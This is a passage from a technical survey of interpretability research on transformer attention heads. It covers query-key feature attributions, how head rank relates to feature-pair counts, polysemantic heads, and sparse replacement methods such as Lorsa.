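The "Aunt Mary Sue" example, with its two interactions and weak cross terms, is the clearest case against a single pair. Suppose each interaction adds 2 to the score and each cross term adds 0.1. The resulting two-by-two table has singular values of 2.1 and 1.9, so the best rank-one approximation would miss 45% of it, measured by squared size. Two is only a lower bound on the rank, and Kamath and colleagues call the two-interaction picture a dramatic oversimplification because several other kinds of interaction also contributed. This bound applies to a single head's table. If two rank-one heads each supplied one of the interactions, their combined table would also have rank two.

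Two interactions also appeared when the model completed a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small). The important features included "opposite" on the query side and "adjective" on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model offer "petit" or similar words, such as "faible", instead of "grand". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

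On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads attended to the right option partly because "correct answer" features interacted with the query-side bias, with no query feature involved. The heads therefore attend to correct answers by default, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice among options. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into A or C, the model's answer changed. They couldn't establish how the model had computed those features, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

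The last case began with a question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found "concordance heads", which attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads", which did so when they didn't. They had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Pairs of yellow and banana features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and pairs of red and banana features did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed one yellow feature and injected one red feature in the yellow prompt, only on the query side of these heads, attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

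This is the best of the tests because it replaces one feature with a rival instead of just deleting something. However, one prompt reveals little about a head. The same heads also checked whether 18 + 5 = 23, using features for numbers five apart, so they evidently respond to many kinds of feature pairs besides the one that explains the banana question.

In most of these cases, one or two kinds of interaction explained the main behaviour, and smaller ones also contributed. But these are counts of kinds, which people identified by grouping similar features. Kamath and colleagues do not report what share of each score the named interactions supplied, so we can't tell from these examples how many dictionary pairs a score needs.

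### How the dictionary changes the count

The number of pairs depends heavily on the SAE. We would describe "Web" and "after 'Web'" in head 5.1 as one interaction, but it already involved two dictionary features on each side, and so four pairs. Ge and colleagues had trained a separate SAE on the output of each layer. The averages they report imply that head 5.1 reads about 560 active features per token, which makes over 300,000 pairs per score. They also trained SAEs on the residual stream itself, and the one just before head 5.1 has about 60 active features per token, which makes about 3,600 pairs per score.

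Liu and Deng calculate how attention scores change when a larger dictionary splits one concept into several features. If a feature with direction $x$ becomes two features, $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, the first has a fraction $\alpha$ of the original score with any key feature. Splitting the concepts on both the query and key sides into ten equal parts turns one cell of the score matrix into 100, each with 1% of the score. The total score doesn't change, and neither does the matrix's rank, since the new rows are multiples of one another. An analyst who counted the cells above some threshold could find one pair with the small dictionary and none with the large one.

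They suggest that splitting is one reason for a large difference between their models. They looked for "query specialists", features that would give over 95% of a head's attention to ten key features if all the key features in the dictionary competed at once. About 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B qualified, but only about 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary was twice as large. This simulation also includes far more competing features than real text, where only a few hundred might be active. In real text, though, removing a specialist changed the predicted head's attention more than removing an equally large ordinary feature in at least 93% of comparisons.

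A dictionary can also lack the feature a head uses. Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of head 10.0 in GPT-2 small represent both the indirect object and the subject, and that deleting either changed the model's output about equally. Their SAEs learned clear features for many indirect objects but few for subjects, an effect they call occlusion, apparently because the subject's features are slightly smaller. In a QK attribution, the subject's contribution would end up in the SAE's reconstruction error or be spread over features with other labels.

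The error itself is often large. The residual-stream SAE that Ge and colleagues trained just before layer 5 captured about 91% of the variance. Because variance measures squared length, the missing part is still about a third as long as the captured part. It might affect a head's score less than this if the head hardly reads the missing directions, or more if it reads mainly those. Replacing the real activation with the reconstruction barely worsened the model's predictions, which suggests that the errors seldom matter much for the final output, but they could still be large in a particular head's score.

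Bad labels are another problem, as feature-pair tables for two heads in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B show. The person who compiled them calculated the scores from the weights, using an SAE with about 16,000 features and ignoring rotary embeddings, and found that many of the automatic labels were poor and many features were still mixed. In head 7, a feature labelled as conditional phrases scored 0.328 with itself, and one labelled as technical terms for performance scored 0.322. They scored −0.327 and −0.324 with each other. In a rank-one table, the products of the two diagonals are equal, and here they are almost equal, at 0.105 and 0.106.

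Head 7 may treat two unrelated features as opposite ends of one direction, as the counterargument to the hope that low rank makes attribution easier predicts. But the SAE may have learned two nearly opposite directions for a single property, and then any head's table would show the same pattern. Measuring the angle between the two dictionary directions would distinguish these explanations, which the labels can't do.

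### Competition between keys

A token with a large attention score gets little attention if another token's score is even larger. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms in the score for every key position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the terms that keep attention away from a competing token.

With two keys, this problem can be solved exactly by splitting the difference between their scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, because the softmax makes the ratio of their attention weights equal to $e^{s_1 - s_2}$. In the worked example, suppose a second token has the same key readings except that it lacks the title feature. Its readings add up to 1 and its score is 2. The difference of 6 comes entirely from the title column, because everything the two tokens share cancels out. *Copy Suppression* applies this method to head 10.7 of GPT-2 small by replacing the key vector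 with the difference between the keys of the two names.

A long text has thousands of other tokens to compare against, so the analyst has to pick one or use an average. Franco and colleagues used an average, comparing each candidate's effect on one token with its average effect on all tokens. An explanation of score differences also depends on which tokens are compared. The title feature explains why "Aunt" scored higher than an ordinary capitalised word, but not why it scored higher than an earlier "Mr."

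### Turning feature pairs into rules

Friedman and colleagues tried to get from single prompts to general statements. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), they combine feature pairs with what the head then writes, and describe three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates an output feature when one feature follows another, as when a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English".
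- An absence rule suppresses it, as when "Montreal" followed by "speaks" does not lead to "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than something else.

Absence rules are a form of competition between keys. One feature in GPT-2 small responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature activates less strongly. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained such a distractor. In the first layer, adding the distractor to the start of a text reduced the feature's activation, and adding more copies reduced it further. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably miss these rules, because those texts lack the distractor.

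To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small. For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that promote it most, and for each key feature, the 100 query features that attend to it most. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by weight or by a gradient on a small sample of text. The rule predicts that the output feature is active if the text contains any of the selected pairs. Some output features needed only one pair, such as "If" followed by "then". Most needed about 100 pairs for a good description, and features in later layers needed more and were harder to predict.

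These results measure how well the rules predict whether an output feature is active. That depends on the OV circuit as well as on where the head attends, so the results do not measure how well the rules predict attention. The researchers assumed that the features a head copies are also the ones that attract its attention, and they note that this can fail. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and respond only if that token is an adjective. The test was also fairly easy because it compared the 100 strongest examples of each feature with 100 random texts in which the feature was inactive. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of "active" predictions that are correct with the share of active cases found. A rule that always predicted "active" would score 0.67 out of 1 on this balanced set.

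The rules at least apply to new text, whereas a QK attribution for one prompt may not. Ge and colleagues list input dependence as a limitation of their work. They found that GPT-2 small uses quite different features to complete "John and Mary" sentences and "Mary and John" sentences, although the same heads take part. Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role on the prompt being studied and don't expect that to be its only role. Other researchers have responded by collecting attributions over many texts or training dictionaries on the attention patterns.

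### Pair counts and rank

No study appears to have measured whether lower-rank heads need fewer feature pairs to explain their scores. The closest is *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, where toy heads mixed features once there were more coordinates to match than the head had dimensions. It doesn't use an SAE, and it leaves open how often such mixing occurs in real models. A direct test would use a single SAE dictionary and count the feature pairs needed to reproduce, say, 90% of the score difference between the chosen token and the alternatives. It would then compare that count across heads whose $W_{QK}$ matrices differ in rank or in the spread of their singular values.

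The algebra suggests that any such relationship would be loose. An idealised concordance head should give a positive score when an object meets its usual colour and a negative score otherwise. With 12 objects, each with its own colour, there are 144 object-colour pairs, yet a rank-three table of scores can give every pair the right sign. Two dimensions place the objects evenly around a unit circle, with each colour at the same angle as its object, and the third subtracts 0.933 from every score. Each match then scores 0.067, the nearest mismatches score −0.067 and the farthest −1.933. The margins are thin, and none of the three directions represents any one object.

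Very different heads can also have the same pair count. If ten features raise a rank-one head's query reading and ten raise its key reading, a list of rules for that head would have 100 entries. A head that matches each of 100 features with its own separate counterpart would also have 100.

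## Attention heads examined across many texts

Ge and colleagues explained head 5.1's attention in the WebM sentence by a match between "Web" and "the previous token was 'Web'". This fits the sentence, but the head mostly depends on a match of two tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) took ordinary passages whose last two tokens had occurred together before, then changed one token so that only the last still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5, another induction head in the same layer, still averaged 0.43. The WebM sentence contains a two-token match, since "in Web" occurs in it twice, but the largest feature pairs involved only "Web".

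To see what heads do beyond a single prompt, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows one head's behaviour over a large body of text, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. An investigation typically goes like this:

1. Choose a head with an extreme value on some measure, such as its average attention to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one.
2. Read the passages where the head attends most strongly and note which tokens attend to which.
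3. Collect the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs, and run principal component analysis (PCA) on each set to see whether the vectors form clusters.
4. Split individual attention scores into feature pairs, and split what the head writes into features in a similar way.
5. Write new sentences to test the resulting guess.

The clusters in step 3 are only a hint, because the directions in which the vectors vary most may not be the ones that affect attention. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the interpretability website Neuronpedia now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

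The procedure worked smoothly for induction. In a poem, one head performed ordinary induction on sounds instead of tokens. It attended from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream" and copied the newline. The main feature pair matched an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a newline after an "ee" sound.

### One head with three jobs

An early head in Haiku was already known to help measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated things. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret". Most of the examples Luger and colleagues read fit one of these three behaviours, which formed separate clusters in the query, key and output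 vectors.

The attributions for years paired a query-side feature for the three-digit ending with a key-side feature for "1", which suggests a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000–1986. Analysts usually run attributions where attention is strong, so they would be unlikely to look at the 13 years for which the rule fails.

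One pair of directions might be enough for the year behaviour, with a query direction shared by all the three-digit endings and a key direction for "1". The whole head needs more than one pair. If its three behaviours shared a single pair, some wrong combination, such as "776" paired with a newline, would score as high as a right one, as in the overloaded toy heads. This head is fairly easy to understand partly because its rank is high enough to separate its behaviours.

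Luger and colleagues also argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, because it can write many different directions to the residual stream. For example, it can put information about years in one direction and information about line widths in another. A neuron writes only one fixed direction, scaled by how strongly it fires. If it fires for two unrelated reasons, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart, which is superposition. The researchers have not determined whether the line-width head is polysemantic without superposition.

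*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that attention heads can mix jobs even without crowding. It describes transformers trained on sequences that combine several independent hidden processes, with information about each process in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. Some heads still contributed to several processes. Training constrains only the sum of what the heads write, so the work can be divided among them in many ways. The division depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training.

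### How common polysemantic heads are

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. They trained an SAE on the combined output of each layer's heads and, for each of the model's 144 heads, picked the ten features with the largest share of their weight in that head. All ten features seemed closely related in only 14 heads.

This is a strict test. If each of a single-purpose head's ten features had a 5% chance of looking out of place, because of a poor label or a flaw in the SAE, the head would fail 40% of the time. But ten features could also miss one of a head's rarer jobs. The features also describe what a head writes, not what makes it attend, so a head could follow one attention rule and still produce outputs that look unrelated.

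The researchers checked one head without using SAEs. Head 10.2 appeared both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to help complete web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each task and disabled the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Disabling head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks.

Head 10.7, in the same layer, is a counterexample. *Copy Suppression* found that it has one main role across GPT-2's training text, attending to earlier tokens that the model is about to repeat and making them less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the probability of "love". When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. When they restricted which tokens could contribute but left the head's output unchanged, 95.2% remained. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had described heads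 like this one as favouring wrong answers, which is a special case of suppressing copies.

A broader survey in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found few heads with one dominant behaviour. Oskin ran Mistral-7B on text from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve kinds, such as attention to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Excluding attention to "sinks", tokens that heads attend to when there is nothing to retrieve, the largest kind made up only 23% of attention for the median head, and 1,005 heads counted as diffuse. But most of these kinds depend on position or repetition, so a head with one rule about meaning would attend at many distances and could also count as diffuse.

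### Many features or one property

Kamath and colleagues had found that the answer-selection head in Haiku attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. In attributions on other examples, including a sentiment classifier and a dialogue, the key features marked some content as relevant, the query features indicated that the model was about to produce that content, and the head copied it. The features differed between examples. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

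Luger and colleagues then asked which features are closest to "correct answer" after the head's key matrix projects them into the key space. These were other features for relevant content, though they were nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The same thing happened on the query side.

The head may mix unrelated features, which overlap in its smaller key space. If so, labeling the resulting direction "correct answer" would be wrong, because the head responds the same way to other things.

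The other interpretation is that the head reads one abstract property, "this is the relevant content", which the dictionary has split among many features. Near-orthogonality between the features doesn't rule this out. Suppose two features of length one each have a component of 0.2 along a shared direction and are otherwise orthogonal. Their cosine is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but a head that reads mainly along the shared direction responds almost identically to both. The head would then follow a simple rule even though the attributions list different features on every prompt.

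The neighbouring features have similar meanings, which favours the second reading. Their closeness alone would be weaker evidence, because the researchers' dictionary has ten million features. If these pointed in random directions in a 128-dimensional key space, a feature's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.44 with it, but random neighbours would not all concern relevant content. The same analysis of a year feature in the line-width head returned only other year features, so the method can also find a narrow family where one exists.

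Luger and colleagues lean towards calling the head monosemantic but aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit a lot of text. They would need a description precise enough to be proven wrong before they could test it across the data.

A useful check would be to calculate scores for combinations that don't occur naturally, such as the multiple-choice query feature with the sentiment key feature. If the head responds to only one shared property, these should score about as high as the natural combinations, after adjusting for the features' strengths. If they score much lower, the head is still matching particular kinds of content and would need more than one direction pair. That would fit the researchers' suspicion that this head performs a single, high-rank operation.

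An older study of multiple-choice questions also shows that it can be hard to say what a small subspace represents. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions each without hurting performance when the answers were labelled A, B, C and D. The three dimensions seemed to represent "the Nth item in a list", but this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced those labels with random letters.

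### A rule that fits test sentences better than ordinary text

Another head in Haiku attends mostly between places, people and teams. Tests on specially written sentences suggested that it suppresses attention between items that belong together and so attends to the odd one out, which Luger and colleagues call same-set suppression. The head does not seem to connect teams with their players, since it attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" and not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net.

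They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, though one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

To see how this works, the researchers used the head's weights to compute query vectors for countries and key vectors for cities, then subtracted the average from each set. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average cosine of +0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

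The −0.47 is more informative than the near-zero average for the other countries. Subtracting the average country makes the queries sum to zero, so a city with a negative score for its own country must have slightly positive scores for the others on average. With many countries, that average is almost bound to be near zero, although the individual scores were also close to zero.

Attributing the foreign city's score would not explain why that city gets the attention. Suppose four domestic cities score −2 each and the foreign city scores 0. The foreign city then gets about 65% of the attention among the five, and the feature pairs responsible all contribute to the domestic cities' scores.

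The head's behavior was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved only places from one region. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The tokens alone would not have revealed why, but the largest feature pair joined an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at the "a". An earlier head had put the Zambian feature there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

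Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. The other 51 African countries should have acted like Ivory Coast, but substituting each of them gave a median of 0.27, less than a third of Ivory Coast's attention. The rule predicts which countries the head suppresses here, but something else must explain why Ivory Coast scored so high.

Test sentences can also mislead if they change two things at once. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) first concluded that GPT-2 small's head 3.0 detects whether a token has appeared before, with more false alarms as the number of different tokens grows, but those tests had also made the text longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, the false-alarm rate was 100% even with five different tokens, and Balogh withdrew the label. But a false alarm meant only that a new token gave more than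 10% of its attention to the earlier text. In other tests, the head attended far more to a repeated word than to a random earlier one. It may still prefer duplicates when there are any, as the research on indirect object identification suggests.

### Heads that compare positions on a curve

Some failures occur because the head's comparison needs several dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. The average residual stream vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The model therefore doesn't store the count along a single direction, even though a linear fit to the residual stream predicts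 it with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

Heads that the researchers call boundary heads attend to the previous newline when the current line is almost full. A rank-one head could only multiply a number for the count by a number for the width. The product has no peak where the two nearly match. With two dimensions, we can place each count $i$ and each width $w$ on a circle, at angles $\theta i$ and $\theta w$. If $W_{QK}$ rotates one circle relative to the other by $\theta\epsilon$, the score is

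$$\text{score}(i,w) = \cos\big(\theta\,(w - i - \epsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in Haiku. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths had cosines of at most about 0.25, with the highest values for equal numbers. In a boundary head's query-key space, they lined up almost perfectly, with each count matching a slightly larger width.

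More dimensions make the comparison sharper. With one circle and $\theta = 2°$, a width ten characters away from the best match still scores 0.94. With six dimensions, we could average the scores from three circles with angles of 2°, 4° and 6° per character. The score would then fall to 0.74 at ten characters and 0.15 at twenty. The researchers found that a similar combination of waves describes the curve in Haiku well. The packing also creates small unwanted peaks in the scores, which the softmax suppresses.

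One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar at 5 and at 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish the whole range.

QK attribution described this comparison correctly but in fragments. On one prompt, the top feature pair was "the current character count is 35–50" and "the previous line was 40–60 characters long". Ten features like the first cover the range of character counts. The rotation can be described in one sentence, whereas a table of feature pairs would describe the head piece by piece. However, the researchers say they probably could not have found the curve without first finding the features.

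The researchers also looked at what the counting heads do in other text. In records of code changes, where "@@" separates sections, some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. This led the researchers to insert "@@" into ordinary prose, where it drew the heads' attention and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

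Luger and colleagues guess that many units hidden in attention layers may have a rank of 2–6, roughly the range in which researchers have interpreted features. Others may need nearly the full head dimension. They doubt that sums of rank-one heads could approximate every real head well. Copy suppression, like induction, may be a simple rule that needs high rank, since it matches predictions of nearly every token in GPT-2's vocabulary with earlier copies of that token. By the bound given earlier, even a head that used all 64 dimensions would have typical mismatches of at least about 0.125 if every match scored 1.

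### Which failures come from rank

Lowering the rank would have different effects on these failures, because they have different causes.

| What goes wrong | Likely cause | Effect of lowering the rank |
|---|---|---|
| "Measures line width" doesn't cover years or split words | The head has several jobs | Helps if each job moves to its own head, otherwise mixes them |
| One feature pair describes only part of the counting comparison | The comparison needs several dimensions | Destroys the comparison |
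| The answer-selection head uses different features on each prompt | Either a mixture of features or a property split by the dictionary | Unclear until we know which |
| The foreign city's own score doesn't explain its attention | The other cities have low scores | No direct effect |
| The year rule stops at 1986 | The researchers first saw only examples that fit | No direct effect |

Superposition is the least supported explanation for any particular failure here. The answer-selection head might be an example, but the evidence so far suggests it probably isn't. Luger and colleagues also had no confirmed case of an attention feature spread over several heads in a real language model, although *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports learned query and key components with weight in every head of a layer.

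Superposition may still be common, because HeadVis starts from the examples where a head attends most strongly, and interference from overlapping features would often be weaker and spread over many texts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the subspace found for a known set of features may also contain other features. They consider this less likely for character counts, which are active on almost every token and so leave little room for other features.

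Luger and colleagues propose replacing the line-width head with three heads, one for each behaviour, and checking whether their combined output matches the original. If it does, the head was complicated mainly because it had several behaviours. If it doesn't, the remaining difference would be a good place to look for superposition.

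## Learned decompositions into query-key features

Researchers have also tried to decompose whole attention layers by training sets of simple components to reproduce a layer's attention patterns or outputs. If rank-one components were enough, we could describe a head of any rank as a list of direction pairs and try to label each pair.

### A penalty on rank

At Anthropic, Jermyn and colleagues, who present their results as preliminary, started with an "attention replacement layer". It has many more heads than the layer it replaces and learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They did not fix the rank of the new heads in advance. Instead, each head adds a penalty to the training loss:

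$$\Big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\Big)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1 .$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising it pushes small singular values to zero, which lowers the rank.

Two examples show why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose one head handles two unrelated skip-trigrams, each using one direction pair of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. Both norms are 2, so the penalty is $4^\beta$. Two separate heads would have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total, so splitting the head lowers the penalty if $\beta$ is above ½. Now suppose an induction head matches tokens along ten directions and copies whatever it finds along ten others. Its penalty is $100^\beta$. Replacing it with rank-one heads would take 100 of them, one for each combination of a matching direction and a copying direction,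 with a total penalty of 100. Keeping the head whole therefore gives a lower penalty if $\beta$ is below 1.

With such a penalty, the rank of each trained head should show how many directions the head needs for its task. The replacement layer learned some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues mostly blame the training, which they found hard to scale to many heads. They also had no clear measure for comparing designs. They think the approach could probably work, but they moved on to smaller experiments.

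### One query feature for each key feature

One of these experiments, QK diagonalisation, tests rank-one parts more directly. Two encoders turn a head's query and key vectors into feature strengths, $f_i$ for the query and $g_i$ for the key, and query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$:

$$\text{score}(q,k)\approx\sum_i f_i(q)\,g_i(k).$$

Training compares the softmax of these sums with the head's actual attention pattern, and additional penalties keep most of the strengths at zero. In the rank-one version, each encoder reads each feature along a single direction.

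A head's singular direction pairs already give its scores exactly, as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ terms of this form, so learned features are an improvement only if far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to find a rank-one version that met this condition and also reduced the normalised squared error to about 0.25, where 0 would be a perfect match to the attention pattern.

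In almost every variation, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the decomposition's performance. Adding more features didn't reduce the error, though it usually does in an autoencoder. With training on one head at a time, most of the extra features never became active. With training on all the heads in a layer together, the extra features were active but cancelled out, half raising attention scores and half lowering them.

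The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many did more than match identical tokens. One handled surnames, another handled syllables in words starting with C or K, and a third handled words for directions. Induction suits this form well because its feature-pair table is already roughly diagonal.

Jermyn and colleagues offer two explanations for why rank-one features failed elsewhere. Perhaps no reasonable number of these features can reproduce how a head attends, or the team had not found the right way to train them. They suspect the first, so they turned to higher-rank features, in which each encoder produces a short vector instead of a number and the score is the dot product of the two vectors.

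The circular comparison in Haiku's boundary heads shows what this could gain. Leaving out the offset, the score for a line width $w$ and a character count $i$ is

$$\cos\theta(w-i)=\cos\theta w\,\cos\theta i+\sin\theta w\,\sin\theta i .$$

A rank-two feature can contain the whole comparison between the count and the width. Two rank-one features would split it into a cosine half and a sine half, and neither half alone measures how close the two values are.

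The diagonal rule is a separate restriction from low rank, so the failure may not be due to rank alone. Suppose a query feature for "about to name a person" should attend to names, titles and pronouns. The diagonal form must either repeat the query feature three times or merge the three key features into one direction, which would be harder to label.

### Any query feature with any key feature

In the winter of 2023–24, researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme trained two dictionaries of 2,400 features on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, one for queries and one for keys. Their method had no diagonal rule, so any query feature could interact with any key feature, with a different strength in each of the layer's 12 heads.

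The researchers mainly trained their decomposition to reconstruct the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors. Much of the variation in those vectors only affects scores that are too low to matter after the softmax. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the vectors instead, they needed about 16,000 features to match the attention patterns comparably well. Splitting a score among the features of an ordinary SAE may therefore produce many terms for differences that hardly change where the head attends.

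Only 14–20 features were active at a time in each dictionary, and putting the reconstructed patterns into the model hardly worsened its predictions. This test is fairly lenient because even removing the patterns worsened predictions less than removing other parts of the model. Still, the result suggests that the pairing rule was part of the problem with QK diagonalisation, although the two experiments used different models and training losses.

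The researchers then trained a mask to delete feature pairs. It could remove more than 99.9% of the roughly 69 million entries in the full grid (2,400 × 2,400 × 12), leaving 25,000–51,000. But most of the grid was empty before masking, because 80–95% of the features in the dictionaries had died. If 80% of the features on each side are dead, 96% of the grid is empty, and if 95% are dead, 99.75% is empty. The mask may therefore have kept anywhere from about 1% to 30% of the pairs of live features.

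Some of the surviving pairs were interpretable. One joined months with numbers that could be days of the month. Name-mover head 10.0 and copy-suppression head 10.7 relied most on the same pair when attending to names, although the first promotes those names as predictions and the second suppresses them. Many other features and pairs were opaque, and on average the features were active more often than those of a residual-stream SAE. One frequently active query feature directed several heads to the start of the text, a common attention sink.

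### Few pairs and low rank

The mask looks for a short list of feature pairs, while the penalty in the replacement layer looks for low rank. These two kinds of simplicity can pull in opposite directions. Take the three features 120° apart in a plane, and the rank-two head whose $W_{QK}$ is the identity. Its feature-pair table is $T$, and beside it is a table $M$ that keeps only the matching pairs, with their scores raised to 1.5:

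$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&0&0\\[2pt]0&\tfrac32&0\\[2pt]0&0&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}.$$

$T$ has rank two despite having nine filled cells. $M$ has only three filled cells but rank three, so no head with a two-dimensional residual stream could have $M$ as its table.

Yet $M$ describes the head's attention perfectly if every key holds exactly one feature at strength 1. $M$ equals $T$ with ½ added to every cell, which then raises all of a query's scores by the same amount and leaves the softmax output unchanged. The six entries of −½ in $T$ come from the overlap between features, so leaving them out gives a clearer account of what the head does.

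The two tables disagree when features occur together. For a query with $f_1$, a key with both $f_2$ and $f_3$ scores −1 in $T$, while a key with $f_2$ alone scores −½. In $M$ both keys score 0. A sparse list of pairs can therefore be accurate on ordinary text, where few features occur together, and wrong on rare combinations.

In GPT-2 small, the mask left about 2,000–4,000 pairs per head on average. With hundreds of live features on each side, a masked table could have a rank well above the head's limit of 64.

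### One direction out, many directions in

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the best-known sparse replacement for attention layers. Lorsa replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at each token. "Low-rank" refers to the OV circuit. Each head reads one direction at the positions it attends to and writes one direction to the residual stream, but its query and key vectors are as long as those of the original heads.

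| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Directions read and written in the OV circuit | 1 | 1 |
| QK dimension | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |

In a 2025 version of the paper, He and colleagues write that one-dimensional QK circuits would be ideal. But when they tried QK dimensions below the original 64 in Pythia-160M, with the number of parameters fixed, the replacement became much worse at predicting the layer's output. Smaller QK circuits left room for more of them, but the extra circuits evidently didn't make up for the lost dimensions. He and colleagues suggest that the units of attention may need several QK dimensions.

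One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", but its attention depends on more than one pair of query and key features. It matches query features for the current token, such as "with", "thank" or "do", with key features for a "you" that followed the same token earlier. A rank-one QK circuit could score "you" above other words, but it couldn't match each of these tokens with its own earlier occurrence.

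To keep full-size QK circuits practical, Lorsa shares each one among a group of heads, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Heads in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. In some groups the heads had no clear relation in meaning, so a single QK circuit serves unrelated functions. For those groups, splitting the outputs into single directions leaves the attention side as mixed as before.

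He et al. scored interpretability with GPT-4o. The model wrote an explanation of a Lorsa head from eight of its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict the head's activity on four other strong examples and four random ones. They also tested explanations of which earlier tokens contributed to the head's output. Across 24 comparisons with SAE features in Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored higher in six, lower in three, and tied in 15.

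These scores provide little information about query-key features. An earlier token's contribution depends on both how much attention it gets and what the head reads there, so an explanation can predict the contribution well without identifying what in the query and key produced the attention. In the later version, He and colleagues add a new type, "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of tokens.

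### Splitting the weight matrices themselves

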